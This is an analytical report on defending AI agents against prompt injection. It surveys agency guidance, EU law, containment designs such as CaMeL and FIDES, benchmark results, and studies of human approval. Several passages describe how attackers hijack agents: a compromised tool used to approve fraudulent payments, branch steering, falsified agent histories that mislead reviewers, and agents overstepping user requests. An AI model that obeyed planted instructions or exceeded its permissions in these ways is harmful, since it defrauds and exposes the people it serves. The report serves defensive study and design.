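The most authoritative support for caution about AI agents is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five other agencies from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. CISA (2026), the US civilian cyber-security agency and a co-author, announced the guidance on 1 May.

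The agencies tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. Deployment should begin with clearly defined tasks and expand in steps. Until testing methods and standards mature, organisations should assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and prioritise resilience, reversibility and containment over efficiency. The agencies also suggest considering other solutions before choosing an agent, including dropping a low-value process. Arguments that delay does harm tend to leave that option out, since they compare the AI system only with how people do the work now.

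The agencies describe a hypothetical company that lets an agent approve purchases and write to suppliers. To reduce friction, the company gives the agent wide access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once, at the start. Other agents come to rely on this agent's output without checking it. An attacker then breaks into a tool that the agent uses, which the company considered low-risk, and gains the agent's full access through it. The attacker sends carefully crafted requests that get the agent to change contracts and approve payments, which an ordinary user could not do. No alert goes off, and the logs look normal because the agent acted under its own trusted identity, so the company takes longer to notice the fraud.

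A more robust model might have refused some of those requests. But the company would still have had an agent with far too much access, permissions that nobody had reviewed since the first day, and logs in which the attacker's actions could not be distinguished from the agent's normal work. Evidence that a model resists manipulation would therefore not be enough to justify this deployment. The company would have to show that the whole system, including minor tools, withstands attack, and show it again whenever it added a tool or permission.

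One of the six co-authors is the US National Security Agency, which belongs to the Department of War. In its January strategy, the department judged slowness a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". The guidance is only advice, and organisations decide for themselves which of their tasks are low-risk. A military office that uses an agent to arrange travel could follow both the guidance and the strategy. But planning a campaign or choosing a target is not low-risk on any ordinary reading, so a commander who gives that work to agents, as the strategy intends, goes against the advice of the department's own agency.

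### A weakness that may be permanent

Waiting makes most sense if a remedy is coming, and prompt injection may never have one. Language models have no enforced boundary between commands and data, so David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, another of the six agencies, thinks it "very possible" that nobody will ever fix the problem as fully as programmers fixed SQL injection.

David C describes a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program with high privileges that someone with low privileges tricks into acting for them, as the attacker did with the procurement agent. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, for example by making it check who authorized each request, but a language model can't make that check reliably. He therefore advises designers to assume that an attacker can do anything the model's tools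 allow, and to ask whether they could accept the result. If they couldn't, he writes, the job "may not be a good use case" for a language model.

David C also expects a wave of breaches like the one SQL injection caused if companies build language models into most of their software without designing for prompt injection. Security specialists have known about SQL injection for nearly 30 years, yet attacks didn't peak until around 2010, when many websites depended on databases and few had protected them. A decade of breaches followed before safer defaults made the attack rare. This time could be worse, because website owners could fix SQL injection completely once they chose to, and prompt injection has no such fix.

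David C's argument supports refusing some uses of language models more than it supports waiting. He doesn't ask deployers to wait for a complete fix, which may never come. Where an organisation can tolerate some remaining risk, he recommends making attacks harder and limiting what a model can do when one succeeds. His reasoning applies to current language models, so a different design could change the conclusion.

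### Article 15 of the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 places a legal burden of proof on providers of "high-risk" systems, which include AI that helps keep electricity, water or road traffic safe, and AI in many medical devices. Under Article 15, providers must design these systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to maintain it throughout the system's life.

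The Act uses "robustness" to mean resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies, which is closer to reliability. It covers attackers under "cybersecurity". High-risk systems must resist attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting their vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, providers have to take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks such as tampering with training data or ready-made components, inputs designed to make the model err, and attempts to extract confidential information. Article 15 doesn't mention prompt injection by name, but a planted instruction is fairly clearly an input designed to make the model err.

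Article 15 leaves "appropriate" open to interpretation, because it sets no maximum attack success rate and no minimum amount of red-teaming. Providers of most high-risk systems, including those for power and water, also assess their own compliance without an outside body. The Act has large gaps in critical domains, since it exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes and leaves cars and aircraft mostly to their own safety laws.

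The duties do not apply yet. Providers of stand-alone systems, such as those for power grids, originally had to comply from 2 August 2026, and makers of regulated products containing AI had another year. In July, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

One reason was that companies had no technical standards to follow. A company that meets an official standard can presume that it complies with the matching part of the Act. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the European Commission asked two standards bodies in May 2023 to write the standards, and they missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

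Companies can keep selling high-risk systems during the postponement, and the Act mostly exempts systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their makers significantly change the design. Europe has delayed the requirement for evidence but not deployment, which is close to the opposite of what advocates of waiting want.

In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) criticises the Act from the other side, for asking too much of high-risk systems. Raposo also thinks the Omnibus is mostly cosmetic because lawmakers only bought themselves time. It is hard to tell whether the Act asks too much on resistance to attack, because until the relevant standards exist, providers can only guess how much testing will be enough.

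### Anthropic's pause on releases

A developer can also hold itself to a standard. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said the company had paused the general release of new frontier models, its most capable ones, until it improves its misuse classifiers. These are filters intended to detect attempts to use a model for harm, such as a cyberattack. Anthropic found that they were "not yet at the standard" it thinks more capable models require, according to a passage quoted in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). The pause has delayed some launches.

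Anthropic separately decided to delay training its next model by at least six weeks. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company wants the time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, and that Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Unlike the pause on releases, the training delay does not depend on a safeguard against attack meeting a set standard.

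The pause shows that a company under heavy commercial pressure can judge a safeguard inadequate and hold back products it could have sold. But it is a limited precedent for critical domains. Misuse filters guard mainly against jailbreaks, so the pause is weak evidence of whether Anthropic would hold back a model vulnerable to prompt injection. Anthropic also sets the standard and decides when it has met it. The company has given outside evaluators, including the testing group METR, access to its models similar to what its employees have, which should make its judgement easier to check.

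In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a halt to AI development as infeasible and undesirable, and accepts that nobody can reduce the risks to zero. But he wants governments to have some power to hold models back. In June he called for mandatory testing for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported.

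He has also compared two ways of slowing AI down: limiting the computing power for research, or blocking new models until matching safeguards exist. Johnson reports that he prefers the second because it gives companies a reason to build safer technology. The same reasoning favours a robustness standard over a fixed delay. A company that can't sell its model until the filters work has a strong reason to improve them, but a six-week delay ends even if no one has improved them.

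### When a standard nobody can meet becomes a ban

Critics of waiting object that a standard no system can meet amounts to a ban. Even the six agencies, which favor caution, write that the gaps in today's evaluation methods make reliable validation of agent security "nearly impossible", and if David C is right, time may not help. A hospital that waited for proof of robustness could wait indefinitely, while its patients missed any benefit the system would have brought. The objection succeeds against a demand for complete robustness.

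Advocates of waiting can reply that the standard should rise in steps as the stakes rise, as it does for medical devices. The six agencies recommend a similar approach they call progressive deployment. An organisation first gives an agent little access and independence, keeps testing it, and extends or withdraws its powers according to the results.

A rough calculation shows how far this reply goes. Suppose a company will accept an expected loss of B a year from attacks on an agent. It expects n attempts a year, and each success would cost it c. The highest success rate per attempt that it can accept is then

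$$p_{\max}=\frac{B}{n\,c}$$

To be 95% confident that the real rate is below p<sub>max</sub>, the company needs its red team to fail about 3/p<sub>max</sub> times in a row. If the real rate were p<sub>max</sub>, a run of failures that long would happen only about 5% of the time. The table assumes that the company accepts a loss of $1,000 a year and expects 1,000 attempts.

| What the agent does | Cost of one successful attack | Highest acceptable success rate per attempt | Failed attacks needed as evidence |
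|---|---|---|---|
| Sorts incoming mail | $100 | 1% | 300 |
| Pays invoices | $10,000 | 0.01% | 30,000 |
| Runs factory machinery | $10 million | 0.00001% | 30 million |

A small red team could make 300 serious attempts, or perhaps 30,000 with automated help. A computer could generate 30 million, but most would be near-copies of one another and add little evidence. Even the smaller numbers are minimums, since more attempts would be needed if they were not independent or if real attackers were more skilled than the red team. The calculation also treats one loss of $10 million as equal to 100,000 losses of $100, and few people would consider them equal if the large loss included deaths.

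Staging therefore resolves the objection for mail and perhaps for invoices. For machinery that can kill, the standard is still effectively a ban, at least on agents that strangers can reach. Some advocates of waiting will accept such a ban, as David C does for jobs that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

An agent that sorts mail for a year without incident has mostly shown that it is reliable. Its record says little about whether it can withstand skilled attackers, because few of them bother with a target worth $100. Better attackers will target it once it can pay invoices. Before the company grants the agent new powers, the red team should therefore give it those powers in a test environment cut off from real accounts and attack it there. The six agencies recommend using such environments and testing agents at different levels of autonomy. Somebody also has to approve each increase in access,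 because permissions can grow unnoticed when a company reviews them only at the start.

Under the formula, the company can also meet the standard without a better model. If a safety switch that the agent can't override limits the damage from a successful attack to $10,000 instead of $10 million, the company needs 30,000 failed attacks as evidence instead of 30 million.

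## The case for deploying now but limiting what a fooled model can do

A third group accepts that attackers will sometimes fool the model and wants to deploy it anyway, inside a system that limits the harm. These supporters of containment work mainly on c, the damage an attacker can do once the model is fooled, whereas advocates of waiting mostly want developers to show that p, the chance that an attempt succeeds, is small. The great advantage of containment is that engineers can often establish c by inspecting ordinary software. An assistant without a payment tool can't pay a fraudster, whatever an email persuades it to attempt, and no amount of red-teaming gives the same certainty about p. Training a model to resist attacks still helps, because it lowers p for attacks that could do damage despite the containment.

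### Confused deputies and least privilege

Containment addresses a problem older than language models. In 1988 the programmer Norm Hardy described a compiler, a program that translates code, running on a shared computer. The compiler could write to a directory of system files because it recorded usage statistics there, and users could tell it where to save their debugging output. One user gave it the name of the company's billing file in that directory, and the compiler overwrote the billing records. The user did not have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, and it used that permission on the user's behalf. Hardy called such a program a confused deputy, the term that David C applies to language models. Hardy's remedy was to have each request carry the user's permission, so that the compiler could write only where the user could.

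Least privilege limits the damage more crudely, by giving the deputy less access to misuse. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body of leading AI developers, describes some products that let a user permit a tool for a single task or grant one-time access to sensitive information. Others have a logged-out mode, in which the agent browses without the user's passwords. The brief acknowledges that such limits can be inconvenient. An agent that updates a calendar every day from the user's inbox needs daily access to both, and if it lost its permissions after each task, it would have to ask for them again each morning.

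Some security specialists warn against what they call the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate with the outside world. An agent with all three can read a stranger's instructions, find a confidential file and send it out. The Forum describes a proposal to forbid any agent from having all three. The developer of an email assistant could comply by letting it read mail only from trusted senders, restricting which parts of the inbox it can open, or allowing outgoing mail only to approved recipients.

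The rule is easy to check, but it covers only the theft of data. A stranger's email could still get the assistant to delete messages or pay a false invoice, since neither requires private data to leave the system. Splitting the work between two agents doesn't help if one passes the stranger's text to the other. Many people want an email assistant because it can read anyone's messages, look things up in their own files and reply.

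### CaMeL and the malicious email

CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues, *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, 2025) is meant to let an agent have all of these abilities more safely. It uses one language model to plan and another to read, and puts an ordinary program between them and the tools. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on the system, traces the split between planning and reading to a 2023 proposal by the programmer Simon Willison, and the labels on data to computer-security research from the 1970s.

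Suppose the user asks the assistant to summarise this week's emails about invoices and send the summary to Maria, the accountant. One of those emails is the stranger's, with its planted instructions to forward files and make a payment. The planning model receives the user's request and nothing else. It writes a short program in a restricted form of the Python language, roughly like this:

```
emails  = search_inbox("invoice", "this week")
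summary = ask_reader("Summarise these emails", emails)
address = look_up_contact("Maria")
send_email(address, summary)
```

An interpreter, which is conventional software with no language model, then runs the program line by line and makes every tool call itself. It fetches the emails and labels each one with its source and who may read it. On the second line, it passes the emails to the reading model, which has no tools. The stranger's instructions may well fool this model, but it can only return text. The interpreter stores that text as "summary", labels it as partly the stranger's, and never shows it to the planning model, so the text can't change the plan.

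The interpreter checks the call against the developer's policies before sending anything. A policy for email might require that the recipient's address come from the user or the user's contacts. Maria's address meets this requirement, so the interpreter sends the email. The stranger receives no money or files because the program has no steps for making payments or forwarding files.

The labels matter more if the user asks the assistant to send the summary to an address given in one of the emails. The reading model then has to extract an address that the stranger may have supplied. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a mathematical treatment of agents, works through a similar case and shows that the address keeps its untrusted label wherever the program uses it. A policy can therefore block the email or refer it to the user.

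CaMeL guarantees that untrusted text can't add a tool call to the plan. Where its policies cover the case, it also guarantees that a value from that text can't be used where a trusted one is required. These guarantees hold however cleverly the stranger writes, because the design doesn't rely on recognising attacks. But a stranger who fools the reading model can still make the summary false, for example by adding a debt that doesn't exist, and Maria will receive it under the user's name.

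The guarantee also has gaps. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to groups of agents, describes "branch steering", in which an attacker influences which of a program's existing branches runs. For example, if the planning model writes a program that pays an invoice today when the supplier's email calls it urgent and next month otherwise, a stranger who writes the email can choose between those two dates but can't add a third option. The paper also acknowledges a flaw in the interpreter, which can label a value as trusted even when an untrusted condition determined it. Better programming should fix that flaw, but branch steering is harder to remove because users often want the agent's actions to depend on what an email says.

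CaMeL also can't do some jobs. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) points out that separating planning from reading doesn't work when the untrusted data specifies the sequence of actions. For example, if the user tells the assistant to do whatever Maria's email asks, the planning model can't write the program without reading the email.

### FIDES and the price of its guarantees

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a more flexible system designed at Microsoft. CaMeL's planning model writes its whole program before any email arrives, while the FIDES planner chooses each step after the previous one finishes. To keep strangers from influencing those choices, FIDES replaces untrusted text with a placeholder, which the planner can pass to a tool without seeing the text.

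Every piece of data has a label saying whether it is trusted, and a set R of people who may read it. When the system combines items x and y into a new item z, it treats z as trusted only if both x and y are, and it lets someone read z only if they may read both:

$$R(z)=R(x)\cap R(y)$$

Suppose the user, the stranger and Maria may all read the stranger's email, but only the user and Maria may read a contract. A reply that draws on both documents can then go to Maria but not to the stranger. A separate FIDES policy permits a consequential action, such as a payment, only if nothing untrusted influenced the decision to take it.

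Sometimes the planner can't choose its next step without knowing what an email says. It can open the placeholder, but FIDES will then treat its later decisions as untrusted and block consequential actions. Or it can ask a separate model that has no tools and must choose from a fixed list of answers. A choice among k answers carries at most log₂ k bits, so a yes or no carries at most one bit, which is too little to hold an instruction. The planner could ask whether any email requests a meeting and, if so, have the details copied into the calendar without seeing them itself. A stranger could still book a bogus meeting this way, and one bit is enough to do serious damage if the question is whether to release a payment. Costa and colleagues left this feature out of the version they tested.

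They prove that their method can guarantee "explicit secrecy", meaning that confidential data doesn't flow directly to anyone who isn't allowed to read it. Someone who can see which tools the agent calls, and in what order, may still infer something about the data. Preventing that would mean forbidding almost any publicly visible action once the agent has read something confidential, which they consider too restrictive.

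The researchers tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks with attacks planted in the data. An ordinary agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o carried out 152 of the planted instructions. FIDES carried out 21 with its policy checks switched off and none with them on. The count fell to zero partly because the researchers had marked as untrusted every field that any of the benchmark's attacks used. Someone deploying a real agent doesn't know in advance which fields attackers will use, and a field wrongly marked as trusted would leave the agent open to attack.

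The checks also made the agent less useful. The table gives the percentage of tasks that each agent completed when nobody was attacking.

| Agent, built on GPT-4o | Office | Travel | Banking | Messaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent with policy checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with policy checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

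Some of this loss occurred because GPT-4o handled placeholders poorly. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%. But better models won't eliminate the loss, because many of the failed banking tasks required the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which FIDES is designed to prevent.

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that comparisons of this kind are unfair to containment. An ordinary agent is too dangerous to use unchecked for important work, so in practice it asks a person to approve every consequential action. The researchers therefore measured the share of tasks an agent could finish without asking anyone. On AgentDojo, an ordinary agent built on OpenAI's o3-mini finished 24.3%, FIDES 50.1%, and their own system, Prudentia, 59.1%. Prudentia improves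 on FIDES mainly by telling the planner the policies, so that it can look for a plan that complies.

This argument is good where the alternative is approval at every step. But where a company would otherwise let the agent run unsupervised, the relevant drawback is still the tasks it no longer completes. The technology is also moving beyond research. In May, Microsoft (2026) added FIDES as an experimental feature to its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents.

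### Ten defences under adaptive attack

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences, including CaMeL, against static and adaptive attacks. The static test used AgentDojo's standard attack. In the adaptive test, a language model wrote an injection and revised it over six rounds. The model was told only how many times the injection had worked, not which defence was in use.

The results below are for an agent built on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. Each of the 389 test scenarios pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal, and attack success is the percentage of scenarios in which the attacker achieved that goal.

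| Defence | How it works | Success, static attack | Success, adaptive attack | Tasks completed when not attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 58.6 | 52.4 | 66.7 |
| Reminder | Warns the model before each piece of outside text | 39.3 | 40.4 | 68.4 |
| Spotlighting | Marks where outside text begins and ends | 51.7 | 46.8 | 59.6 |
| PromptGuard | Classifier removes suspicious sentences | 54.2 | 49.4 | 63.2 |
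| PIGuard | Classifier removes suspicious sentences | 0.0 | 28.0 | 43.9 |
| ProtectAI | Classifier removes suspicious sentences | 7.2 | 15.4 | 47.4 |
| DataFilter | Language model removes planted instructions | 12.6 | 33.4 | 64.9 |
| Progent | Restricts tools to those the request needs | 8.2 | 7.7 | 63.2 |
| DRIFT | Compares actions with a plan made in advance | 2.6 | 6.4 | 49.1 |
| ROPE | Blocks sensitive values that came from outside | 6.4 | 4.4 | 59.6 |
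| CaMeL | Separates planning from reading and tracks labels | 0.0 | 0.0 | 26.3 |

PIGuard would have looked perfect if Ma and colleagues had run only the static test. Some adaptive figures are lower than the static ones because the adaptive test required newly written attacks. A real attacker would use whichever kind worked better.

The defences that held best restrict what the agent can do rather than relying on detecting malicious text. Across five models, attacks on CaMeL succeeded in at most 1.8% of scenarios, all of them in the travel tasks. The true rate may be lower, because Costa and colleagues found by hand that AgentDojo had counted some harmless outcomes in its travel tasks as successful attacks. But CaMeL lowered the completion rate for ordinary tasks by 25 to 51 percentage points, depending on the model. ROPE lowered it by only 7 points for the GPT-4o-mini agent, though four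 of ROPE's five designers also worked on AutoDojo, so a test by outsiders would be welcome.

These losses in task completion can also vary sharply with the kind of work. On AgentDyn, a second benchmark with more open-ended tasks, the two models tested completed less than 7% of tasks with Progent, compared with 47% and 37% without it. Ma and colleagues didn't test CaMeL on AgentDyn, but the AgentDyn paper had already reported no successful attacks and no completed tasks with it. AutoDojo omits AgentDojo's office tasks, which are closest to an email assistant's work. FIDES did comparatively well on those, so CaMeL could reduce such an assistant's task completion less than the table suggests.

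Whether containment is worthwhile also depends on the model inside it. The adaptive attack worked on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 in only 1.8% of scenarios without any defence. Adding CaMeL reduced that to 0.5% but also cut the share of tasks completed from 70% to 40%. Few people would accept that trade-off for sorting mail, but it could be sensible for moving large sums, especially since six rounds of revision is a small effort and a determined attacker would probably do better against the undefended model than against CaMeL.

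### Requests that leave the action to the content

Ma and colleagues also sorted the users' tasks by how much each request left open. Some requests specify the action and every detail, such as changing an address to one the user typed. Others specify the action but leave details to outside content, such as paying the bill in a certain file. A few leave the action itself open, such as doing everything on a to-do list posted on a web page.

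Attacks succeeded much more often on the open requests. Against the undefended GPT-4o-mini agent, the static attack worked in 43% of scenarios with complete requests, 64% of those with details left open, and 88% of those where the user left the action open. PIGuard stopped all of these static attacks, but the adaptive attack still worked in 17%, 31% and 54% of the scenarios, respectively.

A filter has some chance of noticing a planted request if the user asked for one specific action, because a request for a different action is out of place. But if the user told the agent to follow whatever instructions are on a page, the attacker's instruction can look exactly like the legitimate ones. It doesn't need to address the AI or override anything, because the user has already told the agent to follow it.

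The evidence for the most open requests is thin because AgentDojo has only four, which make up 24 of the 389 scenarios. AgentDyn has twelve, and the pattern appeared there in coding and shopping but not in everyday errands, where the agent read much the same material whatever the user asked.

Progent, DRIFT and ROPE mostly kept attacks rare on open requests too, though Progent let through 5 of 24 on one model. The drawback was that on many of these tasks Progent and DRIFT allowed the agent only to read, so it could report what was on a to-do list but not do any of it.

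This is a serious limitation for the long, loosely defined jobs that people increasingly give to agents. An engineer who tells an agent to work through a list of bug reports from the public is letting strangers influence what it does next. Prudentia partly addresses this by letting the user endorse a document. If an email lists ten chores, the user can read it once and vouch for it, and the agent can then do all ten without separate approvals. That works for a short email but not for hundreds of web pages. Containment works better when the user chooses the action and the content only supplies details. Much office work already has this form. The right sequence of actions depended on what the agent read in only 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks, compared with about 43% of its banking and messaging tasks.

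### Do people catch manipulated actions?

When a policy blocks an action, a system such as FIDES can ask the user whether to allow it, and many agents without such policies ask for approval before every risky step. Kolluri and colleagues assume in their experiments that the user would stop any action that came from an injection. Measurements so far give little support to that assumption.

Users of Claude Code, a coding agent, approve 97% of its requests for permission, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, published in August 2026. Most of the requests are harmless, so that figure proves little by itself. When the company tested reviewers on dangerous commands, they caught 143 of 1,053, or 13.6%, the website Hyrax reports. Their catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier caught 89% of the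 same commands. Anthropic had an interest in this result, because it used the comparison to justify making the classifier the default reviewer. The classifier may also do worse against an attacker who studies it than it did on a fixed set of commands. Even so, reviewers with a 13.6% catch rate reduce an attacker's chance of success by only about a seventh.

People did better in a study with clearer descriptions and no attacker. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Those who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those seven. The most common mistake was allowing a fairly harmless call to the airport, but about a third also let the agent read private messages or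 permanently delete a file.

Another group in Yan's study set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each, and in 81% of cases they chose "ask", which postponed the decision. They then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions the system asked them about. They felt no less in control than the other groups, which suggests that users' confidence is a poor guide to how well a permission system protects them. Every description in the study was honest, so attackers who can disguise an action would presumably get more approvals.

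Other studies help explain these results. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners describe clicking through familiar requests when they are tired or short of time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of requests in a session, and in 31 the request showed a command without making its effect clear. Paying attention may not be enough. In an experiment with 36 people, *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found that participants were often highly confident in a coding agent's work despite missing its hidden defects, even after running checks.

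An attacker can also falsify what the reviewer sees. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) describes an attack that planted false data in a coding agent's record of its own earlier steps. The agent asked permission before adding a malicious change to the project, but its explanation relied on the false record, so the change looked safe. A developer could have caught the attack by examining the change separately, but the agent was meant to save developers that work.

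Human approval is therefore best kept for a few decisions, with better information for each. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) warns that the usual ways of reducing approval requests have their own risks. An "always allow" button silently widens what the agent may do, and a sandbox, a sealed-off area in which the agent can act freely, protects only if someone has configured it correctly. Labels are safer because they let the system request approval only when an action breaks a policy. In the tests with o3-mini, FIDES needed about 19 approvals across the tasks it completed, compared with 48 for the ordinary agent. Labels can also give reviewers the information they most need, such as that a bank account number came from a stranger's email.

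Asking users to approve a whole plan may work better than asking them to approve each step. Hyrax notes that Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans, so they evidently read them, although they may be rejecting plans they dislike rather than dangerous ones. CaMeL suits this approach because its planning model writes the program before any untrusted text arrives, so no stranger can have influenced what the user sees. The user would need a plain-language description, since most people can't check a program.

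### False data and permitted actions

Containment separates permitted actions from forbidden ones, so it is weakest when an attacker can cause harm through a permitted action. Suppose the user asks the assistant to pay the invoice that arrived this morning, but that invoice came from a fraudster and has a false account number. The planning model correctly writes a program with one payment, and the reading model correctly extracts the account number from the invoice. The fraudster gets the money without fooling either model.

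A policy can require that account numbers come from a trusted source. The assistant can then pay suppliers already on the company's books, but it can't pay a new one until someone has checked the details. Careful accounts departments already work this way. Containment in such cases needs a second source of information that the attacker can't write to. Without one, the developer can still cap the amount or have the bank hold the payment for a day.

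Many harmful errors don't involve a payment or any other action that a policy would single out. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* gives the example of a shopping agent that recommends an overpriced product because of fabricated reviews or price comparisons. A medical assistant that summarises a patient's messages for a doctor could leave out an allergy because of text in one of the messages. The assistant would break no rule about tools or recipients, but the patient could be harmed when the doctor relied on the summary.

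The guarantees also assume that the attacker controls only the data. Kolluri and colleagues treat the user, the planning model and the tools as trustworthy, so their system isn't designed to stop jailbreaks. It also doesn't protect against a compromised tool, like the one that let the attacker into the six agencies' hypothetical purchasing system. A compromised tool could attach false labels to data, and the interpreter would enforce its policies using those labels.

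### Machines that must act on their sensors

A self-driving car presents a harder problem because the passenger's trusted request to go to the station doesn't determine when to brake. The car decides that using cameras and other sensors, and anyone can alter the street in front of them. A policy that blocked every action influenced by untrusted data would keep the car parked. Restricting the vision system to a few fixed answers wouldn't help much either, because a wrong yes-or-no answer about whether there is an obstacle ahead is enough to cause a crash.

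Refusing to act is also less safe for a car than for an email assistant. An email can usually wait for someone to review it, but a car on a motorway has to act within the next second, too soon for a passenger to review the decision, and stopping suddenly may be the worst choice.

Engineers can still limit the damage by capping the car's speed and keeping it to streets they have mapped. They can also compare the camera with radar, which helps as long as one alteration can't fool both. But no simple device can tell a car whether the shape ahead is a child or a shadow. Industrial plants are easier to contain because many have protection that doesn't rely on the control software. For example, a mechanical relief valve opens at a set pressure however an AI system interprets its sensor readings.

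A commander can restrict where and when a weapon system may fire and how many shots it may take, which limits the harm it can do if it is deceived. But one permitted shot at the wrong target may kill many people, and an officer who has to approve it may see the same falsified data that the system received. Making the weapon hold fire whenever its inputs look suspicious would protect civilians better, but it would also let the enemy disable the weapon by making its inputs look suspicious.

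## Can a model be made robust in principle?

A self-driving car has to act on whatever strangers put in front of its cameras, so its safety depends largely on the robustness of the model itself. Researchers have proved several theorems about how robust a model can be, and most of them set limits. Each theorem holds only under its own assumptions, and none gives a minimum attack success rate for a commercial model.

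### Geometry in many dimensions

A greyscale picture with 500 pixels is a point in a 500-dimensional space, with one dimension for each pixel's brightness. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied an artificial task in a space of that size. Every point lies on one of two spheres with the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3, and the model has to identify which sphere. A network they trained on 50 million points made no mistakes on 20 million test points. They then searched for errors by moving points along their own sphere, so that the right answer never changed. On the inner sphere, the nearest error they found was on average 0.18 away from a random point. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

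They also proved a limit that applies to any model, however it works. If the model is wrong on a share μ of the inner sphere in n dimensions, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With a 1% error rate and 500 dimensions, the distance is at most about 2.33/22.4, or 0.10. Cutting the error rate to one in a million only doubles this limit, to 0.21.

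The proof uses an isoperimetric inequality, a result about how much of a surface lies close to a region of a given size. Errors on a sphere are farthest from typical points when they form a round cap at one pole. In three dimensions, most of the sphere is far from a cap that covers 1% of it. In 500 dimensions, nearly all of the surface lies close to the equator, wherever the poles are placed, and a 1% cap extends almost to the equator, so most points are close to the cap.

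This limit does not apply to a model that makes no errors, which is possible on this task. A simpler network learned the task perfectly from unlimited fresh examples, and *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) argues that another method can come close with a modest number of examples. Real pictures also don't spread evenly over a sphere. For handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of images and had an average distance of 6.59 from an image. For a real network with a 0.7% error rate, the average distance was 1.3, so the geometry of digits leaves plenty of room for improvement.

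Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a limit that covers even a classifier with no ordinary errors. Take a class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the sphere, and draw a random point from that class. The probability that the classifier gets the point wrong, or that a point with a different label lies within a distance ε, is at least

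$$1-V\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{8}}\;e^{-(n-1)\varepsilon^2/2}$$

V measures how concentrated the class is and equals 1 if its members are spread evenly over the sphere. With V = 1, n = 1,001 and ε = 0.1, the probability is at least 99.6%. This is because everything outside the class covers at least half of the sphere, and when the sphere has many dimensions, expanding that region by a small margin takes in nearly all of the rest.

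If V is 1,000 instead, the formula gives a negative number and guarantees nothing. Images are concentrated because neighbouring pixels are usually similar, and *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) shows that a robust classifier can exist when classes are concentrated enough. The theorem also counts any nearby point with a different label as adversarial, even if that label is correct. Shafahi and colleagues proved a version for ordinary pixel images too, but it is weak when the change to each pixel is capped, as it is in most benchmarks.

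Shafahi and colleagues suspect that an image's complexity affects robustness more than its size does. They proved that enlarging a digit by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels makes no real difference to the limit on robustness. In their experiments, small colour photographs were much easier to attack than enlarged digits with about the same number of pixel values, even after adversarial training. If complexity does matter more, street scenes should be harder to protect than digits.

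### A conflict between accuracy and robustness

The most accurate way to classify ordinary inputs is sometimes easy to attack. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) demonstrates this with a task in which the label is +1 or −1. One strong feature matches the label 95% of the time. Many weak features each lean only slightly towards the label and are mostly noise, with a standard deviation of 1.

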